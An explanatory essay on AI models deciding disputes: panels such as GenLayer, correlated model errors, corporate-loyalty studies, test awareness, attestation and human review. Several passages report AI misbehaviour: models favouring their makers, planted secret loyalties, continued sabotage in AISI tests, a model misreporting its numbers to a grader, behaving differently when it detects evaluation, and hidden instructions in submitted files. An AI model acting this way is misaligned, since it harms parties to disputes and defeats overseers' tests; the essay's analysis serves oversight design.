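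Both approaches are defensible, and the test cannot show which version decided more cases correctly. Opus 4.8 seems to have applied its stricter view consistently, since the one case that moved in a customer's favour followed the same logic. But even a consistently applied rule can favour one side. A company usually holds the login and payment records, so a customer who must prove that he did not make a payment may need evidence that only the company has. Someone should choose such a rule openly before the dispute begins, and a supplier's release of a new model should not change it.

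The three authors have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Ast founded and runs Kleros, George directs its research, and Dean sits on its supervisory board. They recommend using large panels of AI models instead of a single one, and compare the panels to the randomly chosen juries of ancient Athens. Kleros already offers something close to this with people. Their sample is also small and comes from one company. But they have published the data, so others can check the counts, and the finding that two versions of one model can treat the same customers so differently does not depend on the remedy they prefer.

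They also propose that each case record should name the model and version that decided it, and that parties should be able to object to a model with a known leaning. They point out that naming the model in the contract is not enough, because the parties do not control when its developer updates it. A company that knows which version favours it would also have an incentive to write that version into its terms. An operator could reduce the problem by running a fixed set of past disputes through every new version before using it, and publishing which outcomes changed and in whose favour. For a few hundred small claims the computing cost would be modest, and the customer with the $60 charge could learn which side the new version tended to favour before agreeing to let it decide.

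## Is a panel of AI judges safer than one?

If a model's verdicts change from one version to the next, an obvious remedy is to ask several models and follow the majority, as the Kleros team recommended after its test of 99 complaints. GenLayer, a blockchain project, has built a system on this idea. It argues that a group of independent reasoners is more likely to be right than any one of them, and cites a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem is sound, but it only applies to judges who make their mistakes independently, and AI models may not, even if they come from different companies.

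### How GenLayer reaches a verdict

Suppose the client and the freelancer put their $500 into a GenLayer contract instead of one that names a single evaluator. A GenLayer contract can read web pages and query language models, so this one might use them to check whether the site's two pages work. The answer comes from validators, operators who lock up tokens as a deposit and choose which AI model to run. GenLayer's *Optimistic Democracy* and the project's later documentation describe the following procedure.

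1. The network draws five validators at random and makes one of them the leader.
2. The leader opens the website, asks its model whether the pages work, and proposes a result, such as paying the freelancer.
3. The other four normally put the same question to their own models, compare the answers with the leader's, and submit encrypted votes.
4. The validators reveal their votes. If a majority agrees with the leader, the network accepts the result. If not, a new leader may try again, or the case may end as undetermined.
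5. For a limited time, anyone who posts a bond can appeal.
6. If nobody appeals, the result becomes permanent.

An appeal brings in new validators, who first vote on whether to reopen the case. If they vote to reopen it, a new leader proposes a result, and the old and new validators vote on it together, according to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*. The original five hold about half the votes on this panel of ten or so, whereas an ordinary court of appeal would not let judges review their own ruling. The panel roughly doubles with each further appeal until it reaches a majority or includes every active validator, of whom GenLayer allows at most 1,000. Appellants earn a reward if they turn out to be right and may lose their bond if they are wrong.

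GenLayer said in 2025 that its decisions typically cost less than a dollar and take less than an hour. If that holds once real money is at stake, GenLayer would suit a $500 dispute far better than a forum with a $2,500 filing fee.

A GenLayer panel can also check its leader less thoroughly than it appears to. The developer who writes the contract decides how the validators check the leader's answer. They may have to produce exactly the same answer, or a model may judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Some checks test only whether the leader's answer meets certain criteria. In a close case, both "pay" and "refund" might meet them, so the verdict could depend on which validator led. To save on fees, the developer can turn off the comparison and accept the leader's answer, which leaves the decision to a single model.

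Validators can also save money by approving whatever the leader proposes without running their own models. GenLayer's *Announcing Testnet Bradbury* estimated that doing so would make no economic sense if validators earned 60 to 100 times what it costs to run the model. The project planned to check this on a test network.

### The Internet Court

On July 10, 2026, a consortium of 27 companies led by the GenLayer Foundation launched the Internet Court, an open standard that connects existing protocols so that two AI agents can make a deal, put money in escrow and settle a disagreement within one framework. ERC-8183 is one of the contract standards it connects, and GenLayer, Kleros and UMA handle disputes, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026). The article discloses a commercial tie to one of the companies it covers.

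Heurist's *internetcourt* (2026) describes an earlier version, which ran on a test network in March. The two parties wrote down the statement to be judged, guidelines for judging it and the kinds of evidence that would count. If they later agreed on the outcome, the contract settled at once. Otherwise, an AI jury on GenLayer could find for either party or answer "undetermined", which ERC-8183 evaluators cannot do. But the contract needs a rule for who gets the money after an "undetermined" answer, and always refunding the client would still leave the freelancer unpaid.

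Neither account names a dispute that the Internet Court has decided, and Heurist's listing showed four installations, so the case for trusting the court rests on its design. In an undated roadmap, GenLayer wrote that some projects already ran in production on its development tool, Studio, which it called a "fully simulated centralized version" of the network. Parties to a contract that runs on Studio depend on whoever operates the simulation, no matter how many models vote.

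### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet considered an odd number of judges who choose between two answers, one of which is right. Each judge is right with the same probability *p*, and their errors are independent. If *p* is more than one half, a majority of three or more judges is more likely to be right than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the panel grows. If *p* is less than one half, the majority does worse than a single judge, and larger panels do worse still.

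For five judges who are each right 80% of the time, the chances are

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.2048
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.4096
- all five right: 0.8⁵ = 0.3277

These add up to 0.942, so the majority is right about 94% of the time. The panel makes fewer than a third as many mistakes as one judge.

Judges are independent if one judge's error on a case doesn't make the others more or less likely to get it wrong. Encrypting votes stops validators from copying each other, but two models that never communicate can still make the same mistake because they learned from the same texts or because both receive the same badly worded question from the contract.

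Suppose that all five models share one answer in 70% of cases, which is right 80% of the time, and judge independently in the other 30%. The majority's accuracy is then 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.942 = 0.843, or about 84%. The panel loses most of its advantage over a single judge, and adding more judges recovers little of it.

| Number of judges | Majority right if errors are independent | Majority right if 70% of answers are shared |
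|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 94% | 84% |
| 11 | 99% | 86% |
| 23 | 99.9% | 86% |

The 70% figure is only an illustration, but it shows why larger panels on appeal may correct fewer errors than expected. The judges' shared answers are wrong in 14% of all cases, and adding more judges with the same tendencies cannot correct those errors.

Shared answers also make unanimity misleading. If five judges are independent, a unanimous verdict is wrong about 0.1% of the time. In the 70% example, the panel is unanimous in 80% of cases, and about 18% of those verdicts are wrong. A 5–0 vote would then be little stronger evidence than a single model's opinion, though a freelancer who lost by that margin would naturally think an appeal was hopeless.

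Even when its judges make errors independently, a panel does not always beat its best member. If one model is right 95% of the time and four others are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right about 80% of the time, so the operator would do better to use the strong model alone. This matters for GenLayer because its validators may choose cheap models to save money.

### Twenty-six models and one strict examiner

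*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared how three examiners trained by Thailand's Bar Council and 26 language models marked the same 15 answers to a mock bar examination. The examiners and models were given the same questions, official grading rules and reference answers. The examiners had written the questions themselves, so the questions could not have been in the models' training data.

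On two of the three questions, the examiners agreed with each other about as much as three leading models did. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Both groups scored 0.75.

The examiners split on the other question, which asked whether a director's acts bind a company. Three candidates reached the right conclusion but left out the section of the code that justified it. Under the grading rules, a correct conclusion earns 7 or 8 points out of 10 if the reasoning is good and at most 1 if the reasoning is unusable, but there is no rule for answers that omit a decisive section. Examiner A gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8.

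None of the 26 models reproduced A's reading. Twenty-two gave the three answers an average of at least 5 points, and three fell between the two camps. The last, the small GPT-5.4 Nano, averaged 2.33, but it did not consistently mark as A did, and its scores over all 15 answers hardly tracked A's. The 22 lenient models came from many companies and included large and small, expensive and cheap ones.

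Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, the three models that the study examined most closely, mentioned the missing section every time they explained a mark for these answers, but they gave it less weight than A did. If an escrow contract had promised payment for any answer worth at least 5 points, all three models would have approved all three answers, while A would have approved none.

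Two of the three examiners were also lenient, so a majority vote among the humans would have had the same result, but by 2–1. A losing party who knows that one qualified judge took her side has some reason to appeal, and a court can ask why that judge disagreed. GenLayer suggests that people could look for cases worth appealing by watching for minority votes, but there may be none when the models all lean the same way.

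The evidence is narrow because A's disagreement with the others rests on three answers to one question, and nobody has shown that A was right. All the models also received the same instructions and ran at temperature zero, which probably made them agree more than separately configured validators would. Still, switching suppliers would not have helped a candidate who needed a judge to take A's view seriously, or an opponent who stood to gain from it.

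Other tests suggest that models share some habits. Katz and Zamir found rigid rule-following in models from three companies, and all three models' judgments for the Polish examination contained wrong citations. But ChatGPT and Claude differed in the 99-case test, so a panel containing both could have caught something that either alone would have missed.

The Polymarket experiment could measure more directly whether models make the same mistakes. Its best three models each disagreed with UMA in about 10% to 12% of 259 markets. If their disagreements were independent, the expected number of markets where all three disagreed with UMA would be less than one. Counting those markets would therefore be a simple test, although UMA's outcomes are not always correct. In January 2026 GenLayer acknowledged that its panels need "enough reduced correlation" between models to reach correct answers, and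 it was still working out the mathematics for measuring this.

### Quirks and leans

A panel works well against errors that one judge makes for reasons the others do not share. If one validator's browser times out, or one model misreads a server log, the other four can outvote it. A panel also protects against a dishonest operator, since bribing one validator out of five achieves little. A freelancer who hides an instruction in her website's code has to fool three models. GenLayer concedes that attackers have found some instructions that work on every model, and relies on its validators to filter those out.

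Voting does not correct a bias that all the judges share. Suppose all five models place the burden of proof on whoever asks for payment, and the freelancer has lost the log that shows her pages worked. All five will probably vote against her. Having five separate companies run the same model would protect her against a corrupt company, but it would not change where that model places the burden of proof.

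Shared evidence can cause the same trouble. If the web host is down when the validators check the site, they will all see broken pages.

### Who fills the pool?

If the models in a pool differ, whoever chooses them can influence verdicts without tampering with any individual judge. Suppose half of a large pool would decide a close case for the freelancer and half for the client. A random panel of five will favor the client half the time. If client-leaning models rise to 60% of the pool, the client will win about 68% of the time before a panel of five and about 75% before a panel of 11. Appeals then increase the advantage, much as they do for someone who holds most of the tokens in a Kleros court.

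Random selection therefore stops a party from picking the panel, but it reproduces the pool's existing balance. One person may also control several of the validators drawn. GenLayer weights each validator by (0.6 × own stake + 0.4 × delegated stake)^0.5, where delegated stake is what other holders have entrusted to it. The square root is meant to restrain large holders, since doubling a stake adds only about 41% to the weight, but it also lets them gain weight by splitting their stake among several validators. Someone with 420,000 tokens gets about 3.2 times as much weight by running ten validators with the minimum stake of 42,000 as by running one large validator.

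Approved lists of models could keep out weak judges, which is useful because four poor models can outvote a good one. But models are usually admitted to such a list based on how well they agree with human experts. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that this favours the majority's reading, because a model that marked like A would have scored badly and been left off the list. A fairer test would include cases on which qualified people disagree, and would record which side each model takes instead of marking the minority view as an error.

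GenLayer has no binding list, but its suggestions may have a similar effect. GenLayer's *GenVM Configuration* recommends a few models to start with and points validators to suppliers that offer free credits. It also provides a script that tries models in a fixed order. A validator who follows the instructions as written will send text questions to one model, DeepSeek V3.2, unless it is overloaded. If 80% of validators did this, and all validators were equally likely to be drawn, DeepSeek V3.2 would hold a majority on about 94% of five-member panels.

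GenLayer plans to pay validators who vote with the majority and penalise those who don't, which gives operators a reason to choose whichever model best predicts the others' votes. GenLayer has suggested that its foundation could reward the least-used models. Unusual models are useful because they sometimes disagree with the majority, so the reward would help only if it exceeded what operators lost on those votes.

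Panels could also mix people with models. In October 2026, Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, outlined a plan for AI jurors and human arbitrators to hear disputes over AI agents' work, according to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes*. Allaire did not present it as a working service. The Thai results suggest that if the operator drew one of the three examiners at random to sit with two of the leading models, examiner A would be on the panel a third of the time and would then be outvoted 2–1. The human seat would be worth more if a dissent automatically sent the case to a larger panel, at no cost to the losing party.

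A simpler improvement would be to limit each family of models to one seat per panel, so that a popular model could not take three. Somebody would still have to decide what counts as a family and which families to admit, and the parties would need to know which models had judged their case. GenLayer hides this from outsiders because attackers find it harder to trick a model they cannot identify. It could keep the models secret until the vote and publish them afterwards, but as of January it only planned to have validators report their own models. A validator could then claim to run an expensive model while using a cheap one, and the freelancer would have no way to tell.

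## Whose side might an AI judge be on, and could anyone tell?

Even if the freelancer knew which model had judged her $500 website dispute, she would not know whether it was biased towards the client. An AI adjudicator might favour the party that picked it, the company that built or runs it, or AI parties and AI-written statements, or it might pursue some aim of its own. The best evidence comes from a large experiment on whether models protect their makers, and very little comes from actual disputes.

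### The party that picked the model

A human arbitrator may want to please a company that keeps appointing her. A language model lacks that motive because it collects no fees and often has no information about who chose it. But a party can get much the same advantage by choosing a model that already tends to favor its side.

In the Kleros team's test on complaints against the crypto exchange Lemon, customers won 14 cases when Claude Opus 4.7 was the judge but only three when ChatGPT 5.5 was, which suggests how much the choice of model can affect outcomes. A company could gain that much by choosing the model, without bribing anyone or tampering with the software, and could defend the choice by saying it wanted the best judge.

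That is fair evidence, from a single company, that the choice of model can change results. It isn't evidence that companies already pick models for this reason, and it doesn't show whether a model would favour a party because it had been told that party hired it. An experimenter could easily test the second question by giving a model the same file many times and changing only the line that names who hired it.

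### The company that built or runs the model

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether language models play down their makers' controversies. They gathered 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models, three from each company, about them using 25 kinds of question. Some asked whether a story was accurate, others whether the user should boycott the company or how the story reflected on its chief executive. Language models then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for content, tone and completeness, which together measured how favourable it was to the company in the story. Finke and Casper registered the method in advance, so they could not pick the most striking analysis afterwards.

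The measure of partiality adjusts for how favourable each model is overall and how bad each story is. A score of zero means a company's models treat its bad news no more gently than other companies' bad news. A score of one would mean they are as favourable as possible about their maker and as unfavourable as possible about all other companies. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Maker | Its models discussing news about it | Its models grading answers about it |
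|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 (0.135 to 0.161) | 0.003 (−0.023 to 0.022) |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 (0.065 to 0.099) | 0.007 (−0.012 to 0.045) |
| Anthropic | 0.047 (0.031 to 0.064) | −0.005 (−0.023 to 0.013) |
| OpenAI | 0.036 (0.023 to 0.048) | 0.001 (−0.013 to 0.017) |
| Alibaba | 0.004 (−0.015 to 0.022) | 0.016 (−0.010 to 0.038) |
| Meta | −0.003 (−0.017 to 0.012) | 0.004 (−0.016 to 0.020) |
| Google | −0.011 (−0.025 to 0.002) | −0.004 (−0.019 to 0.013) |

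The middle column is strong evidence that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI go easier on their own makers. Even xAI's figure is only about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale, which nobody could detect from one answer. One of the most lopsided answers concerned a complaint that an AI adjudicator could easily face, in which a customer had waited more than a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing problem. Claude Opus 4.7 advised the user not to change anything significant and treated the delay as a question of service quality, not trust.

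The last column is more relevant to judging. Models from the same seven companies did the scoring, and Finke and Casper found no sign that they favoured their own makers in that role. A lack of data is unlikely to explain this, because for each of the four companies whose models showed favouritism in discussion, the range for grading lies entirely below the range for discussing.

The null result is good news for an escrow evaluator that works through a precise checklist, since the graders followed a detailed scoring guide. But the graders scored how favourable an answer was to a company, not whether the company had wronged a customer, so a grader biased towards its maker had no obvious reason to score high or low. Finke and Casper attribute the null result partly to the fact that graders didn't know whose model had written each answer. Yet their formula tests whether graders show favouritism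 in stories about their own maker, and the graders' instructions named that company. A direct test would give models real disputes in which their maker is a party, and then the same disputes with another company's name in its place.

Partiality also varied between versions. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.133 and the newer V4 Pro 0.048. At all four companies, the newest and most capable models were the least partial. That could be progress or coincidence, or newer models may be better at recognising when they are in an experiment.

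The experiment does not show where the partiality comes from. A company might have trained its model to be partial, or caused it by accident, for example by training on text in which its staff write favorably about the company. Finke and Casper also say a model might have come to protect its maker's reputation without anyone teaching it to.

Most disputes do not involve an AI developer, and when one does, the parties can use another company's model. The operator is harder to avoid. A marketplace, for example, has an income to protect and writes the instructions its AI adjudicator follows, and instructions can change a model's behaviour quickly. Finke and Casper recount that, according to xAI's head of engineering, a change to Grok's standing instructions made it refuse queries that turned up sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A marketplace could tilt thousands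 of verdicts with a one-line instruction to resolve doubts in the client's favour.

Someone can also deliberately plant a secret loyalty in an AI judge. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found planted loyalties hard to detect from outside.

### Statements written by AI

The freelancer might write her own account of the website job while the client has an AI draft his. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) found that language models prefer text written by language models, although it didn't test legal statements. A model read two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by a model, and had to recommend one. The version published in 2025 covered 109 products, 100 paper abstracts and 250 film summaries, and the same five models wrote the texts and chose between them. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77%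 and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

The finding is now mostly of historical interest because all five models date from 2024 or earlier. The human comparison was also small and used research assistants, not shoppers. In the 2024 version, those assistants chose GPT-4's paper abstracts 60% of the time, so the models may just have preferred better writing. Laurito and colleagues concluded that the models discriminated against human authors in the product experiment, but left open whether they had done so with papers.

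Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of the original choices to test whether each model prefers its own prose or all of them prefer AI-written text in general. A model that favoured its own prose would choose it more often than predicted from how often all the models choose that text and how often this model chooses AI-written text from any source. The excess was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), so it could easily be zero. A true preference of five points would have shown up in the pooled data 97% of the time.

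Žatuchin sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands and declares this interest, but anyone can recompute the result from public counts. Other studies that Žatuchin reviews had more mixed results. In one from 2026, 20 models judged pairs of equally good answers. Eight tended to favour their own answers, and nine tended to favour the other answers. Other studies found that models favoured models from the same family by 3 to 12 points. Models' preference for their own text therefore seems to be small and to vary by model, while the older models' shared preference for AI-written text was large.

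If all the available models favored the client's prose, asking for a different judge or a panel of five would not help the freelancer. But the client would gain little by finding out which model would judge the case and drafting with that one rather than another. The freelancer could catch up by having almost any AI polish her statement.

That may be sensible advice, but it puts a burden on her. Laurito and colleagues worried that people might, in effect, have to pay for access to a good model to take part in the market. In a dispute, using an AI to tidy her statement could also damage the evidence. The statement matters because it records what she saw and did, and the AI may drop an odd but true detail, or make her sound certain about a date she only half remembers. If the client then catches the error, she looks dishonest.

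The operator is better placed to deal with the problem. It could convert both statements into the same plain format before the judging model reads them and let each side correct its own version, much as the AAA-ICDR system does with its summaries. Žatuchin cites a study in which rewriting two answers in one style cut models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. If a preference for AI-written statements shrank by the same proportion, at least half of it would remain.

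Style probably matters less in disputes than in advertisements. Both advertisements described the same product, so a model had little besides the wording to go on, whereas the website case has a contract and perhaps a server log. Style is most likely to sway a verdict when the judge has only two people's accounts to choose between. An operator could measure this effect by using AI to rewrite one side's statement in a few hundred closed disputes, without changing any facts, and counting how many verdicts change.

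An AI judge might also favour a party that is itself an AI agent. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models to estimate salaries. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the estimate by about 10%, while the real premium for AI jobs in the matched sample was under 3%. All 11 models overestimated salaries for AI jobs relative to comparable jobs, and they did the same with the number of degrees that AI programmes award.

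This is well-controlled evidence that models rate AI highly as a field, but weak evidence that they would favor an AI agent over a human client, since a judge can overestimate programmers' pay and still decide their cases fairly. An AI agent's clearer advantage would be that everything it submitted would be AI-written.

### The model's own aims

An AI judge probably has no stake in whether two web pages worked, but it might have one in whether an operator may shut a model down or whether an AI agent may keep the money in its wallet.

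The evidence is weakest on this question. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested whether models would sabotage research they were assisting. None did so unprompted. When tested on whether they would continue a sabotage attempt, Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. A model that continues sabotage may only be following the existing pattern. None of these tests involved deciding a case, and AISI says its methods are still in development.

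Someone with a $500 claim can reasonably ignore this risk. But a tribunal deciding how people may treat AI systems should probably not leave the decision to an AI, whatever the tests show, for the same reason that a judge steps aside from a case about her own house.

### Reasons, version names and re-runs

A freelancer who loses a dispute with a client will probably look first at the written reasons, but they are poor evidence of whose side the AI judge is on. A model that leaned towards clients could leave that out of its reasons, because in a close case it could find defensible grounds for either result. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) notes that models' explanations do not always match the computations behind their behaviour.

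A false explanation can also mislead a careful reader. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post that its author calls very tentative, describes checking programming tasks on which an automatic grader had accused Claude Fable 5.2 of cheating. The model's account of its work was so convincing that the grader seemed to be at fault, but a closer look at the code showed that the model had misreported the numbers it used. The freelancer has only the judge's explanation, with no code to check it against.

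In Finke and Casper's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 occasionally volunteered that Anthropic had made them and told the user to take that into account. Opus 4.7 once declined to say whether the user should boycott Anthropic, citing an obvious conflict of interest. No other model in the experiment made such disclosures. An operator could require them in every case, but the absence of one would not prove that a model was impartial. Disclosure also doesn't ensure impartiality, since Claude was partial on average even though it sometimes gave the warning.

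The model's name and version are more useful, because other people may have studied that model. A freelancer in a dispute with xAI would have good grounds to object to Grok as the judge. The version has to be exact because verdicts can change a lot from one version to the next. But the parties can't learn the operator's instructions from the name, and two marketplaces can run the same model with opposite rules on who loses when the evidence is unclear.

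Running the case again would not reveal whose side the AI judge was on. A second defeat for the freelancer would show only that the model was consistent, and a changed verdict would show only that the case was close or the model unstable. In the data that Žatuchin reanalysed, one combination of models chose the AI-written film summaries 54% of the time in one run, 66% in another and 70% in a third. For a proper rerun, the freelancer would also need the complete file, the operator's instructions and a version of the model that its developer may already have withdrawn.

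A re-run would be more informative if it changed one thing that shouldn't matter. The examiner could swap the order of the two statements, replace a valued client's name with an unknown one, or put both accounts into the same style. Across 27 runs of the advertising experiment, order decided between 8% and 84% of a model's choices, with a median of 40%. Current models may do better, but an operator can easily have the AI judge every case in both orders and send the case to a person when the answers differ.

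A single altered re-run is still weak evidence about a slight bias. Suppose an AI adjudicator finds for clients in 55% of evenly balanced disputes instead of 50%. An outsider would need about 784 such disputes, or (2.8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05)², to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level. Judging each case twice, with the names swapped the second time, would usually require fewer disputes because both runs share the same evidence. An operator with thousands of cases could run either test, but a freelancer with one case could not.

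### What an attestation proves

The freelancer may also doubt that the named model decided her case. An attestation is cryptographic evidence that a stated program or model processed a stated input. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes one designed for public agencies that use a language model to help assess funding applications. In the website dispute, it would work roughly like this.

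1. Before any case begins, the operator publishes digital fingerprints of the approved model, its instructions and its scoring rules.
2. When the two sides submit their files, the system fingerprints the originals, strips out hidden text that might contain instructions to the model, and records what it removed.
3. A processor loads the model into a sealed area of memory, which even the computer's owner cannot read or alter, and signs a fingerprint of everything it has loaded.
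4. The model judges the case there, and software in the sealed area signs the verdict together with the fingerprints of the files.
5. An outsider compares the signed record with the published list and with the files that the parties submitted.

If the operator had substituted a cheaper model, withheld the freelancer's server log or changed the verdict afterwards, the comparison should expose it. An attestation would therefore also keep GenLayer's validators from misreporting which models they run.

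The signed record would not show that the verdict was fair. Suppose the approved instructions tell the model to find for the client whenever the evidence is unclear. The processor would load that instruction, sign it and produce a flawless record of the ruling against the freelancer. Bicakci acknowledges that a biased model or a bad rule passes the check as long as the operator applies it consistently.

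The design also keeps the instructions secret so that applicants cannot tailor their proposals to the model, which makes sense for research grants. But if the freelancer lost a dispute because of a hidden rule, she could confirm that it applied to everyone but could not read it. An independent examiner could read it for her, or the operator could publish it and accept that some parties will tailor their submissions to it.

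She would still have to trust the maker of the processor, the firmware inside it and the service that checks the signatures. Somebody also has to keep the list of approved models, and Bicakci would prefer an independent party because he sees a conflict of interest if the operator does it. A zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical proof that a computation took place as described, would remove the need to trust the hardware, but Bicakci thinks it currently takes far too much computation for large language models.

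### Tests that a model recognises

Testing a model before appointing it is the natural way to look for partiality, because a tester can run hundreds of disputes twice, swapping the parties' names the second time. But models are increasingly able to detect tests. If a model decides test cases more even-handedly than real ones, a good test result is weak evidence that it will be impartial in real disputes.

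AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The testing group Neo Research also found this ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

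A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently because of it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six behaved worse in the tests, although models on their best behaviour would be expected to do better. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted its performance substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was wrong.

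In peralice's test, adding one sentence to the prompt, saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, cut the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. The share for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The added sentence revealed roughly what the benchmark measured, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's. It comes from a single task, but it suggests that a method of testing can stop working from one release to the next.

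Recognising a test can also make a model look more partial than it is. In the corporate-loyalty experiment, Claude sometimes suspected that a story had been made up to test whether it would accept criticism of Anthropic. A keyword search found signs of this suspicion in 22% of its answers about Anthropic and 9% of its answers about other companies. A model that rejects bad news about its maker because it suspects a test will score as loyal, even if it would accept the same news from a user with a genuine story.

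Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models, is most concerned about a model that can both recognise a test and deceive, because it could appear harmless until someone puts it to work. It argues that outside testers need access to a model's internals. *Probing Evaluation Awareness* supports this with its finding that models carry an internal signal of whether they are being tested, which researchers can read without asking the model. Asking is a poor method because the question itself suggests to the model that it is being tested.

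An AI adjudicator may be easier to test than a general-purpose agent. Safety tests for agents often need an invented company or a staged temptation, which can look artificial. A dispute is only a bundle of documents, so a tester can mix real files from closed cases with new ones. If the tester makes two versions of a file, one with a valued client's name and one with an unknown name, each run should contain only one of them. The model then can't compare the two versions and has little chance of detecting what is being tested.

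Testing can also continue after the appointment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring in use and attempts by auditors to provoke bad behaviour. For an AI adjudicator, monitoring would include comparing how often clients and freelancers win, and doing the same for regulars and newcomers, and for parties who wrote with and without AI. A lopsided result might have an innocent cause, since regular clients may keep better records. Rerunning the same cases with only these details changed could then show whether the difference comes from better evidence or favouritism.

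### Are human judges any easier to read?

Human judges also have hidden leanings, and their written reasons conceal them just as well. Sympathy swayed federal judges in the simulated war crimes appeal, but a defendant who came before one of them in a real case would have had no way of knowing. The researchers found the pattern only by giving different judges files that varied in a few chosen details.

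Researchers have long used the same method outside the courts. Laurito and colleagues modelled their experiment on a Swedish study in which employers received identical job applications with Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names. This let the researchers test for prejudice without relying on what employers said about themselves.

This method suits AI much better than people, because a model can read a second version of a file with no memory of the first. Human judges also know when a case is only part of an experiment.

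People do have some advantages as judges. A party can look into a human arbitrator's former clients, investments and career, and an arbitrator who hides them can lose her reputation. Human biases also differ from person to person, whereas Finke and Casper point out that an AI system's biases are identical across hundreds of millions of instances.

That uniformity also makes a bias easier to find if outsiders can see the verdicts. Researchers can tally a judge's rulings when the court publishes them, but if a marketplace keeps its AI adjudicator's decisions confidential, only the marketplace can check them for bias.

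## Does a human reviewer catch the AI's mistakes?

Most institutions have a person check the AI's work, which may reassure a party who cannot tell whether an AI judge is biased. An arbitrator signs every award in the AAA-ICDR system, a human reviews the output of Arbitrus, and courts in China, Brazil and England leave the judge responsible for the decision. Human sign-off is popular because existing law already covers people who sign bad decisions, and because it requires no access to the inside of a model. It also costs little if the reviewer is quick. The economist Rigissa Megalokonomou, who has tested this kind of checking on teachers, complains in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people tend to assume it works instead of finding out.

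Suppose an AI drafts an award that refuses the freelancer her $500 because her pages were broken. The reviewer will catch the mistake only if he opens the server log himself, since the draft may not mention the log. He needs time to do that and the freedom to disagree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns against measuring reviewers by how many cases they get through, because overruling the system then hurts their careers. Over many cases, he should also sometimes disagree. If he never does, an outsider can't tell whether every draft is sound or he isn't really checking.

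Reviewers who lack time can miss serious mistakes, as they have at the Superior Court of Los Angeles. The court receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, which creditors can win when the defendant does not respond, and only 6% of defendants respond. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen requirements in a file that averages 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) examined 92 randomly chosen requests and found six with defects that should have prevented judgment, none of which the court had rejected. The attorneys were checking creditors' paperwork rather than AI drafts, but four minutes would be no more adequate for reviewing an AI's draft award.

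Sometimes the review does not happen. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reproduces a US federal judge's explanation of a faulty order from July 2025. A law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help write the order, and the court published an early draft before anyone had done the usual checks.

### Planted mistakes

Even a reviewer with time may defer to the machine out of automation bias, the tendency to accept its answers uncritically. This bias is much older than language models, and researchers have documented it in aviation. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) explains why it is hard to prove in an individual case. Showing that a reviewer trusted the machine too much requires knowing the right answer, and the parties to a legal dispute often disagree about what that is.

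Experimenters get around this by planting mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 45.5% when it was wrong. The figure for inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. An arbitrator who has just signed 50 sound drafts is in much the same position as a radiologist who has just seen ten correct suggestions.

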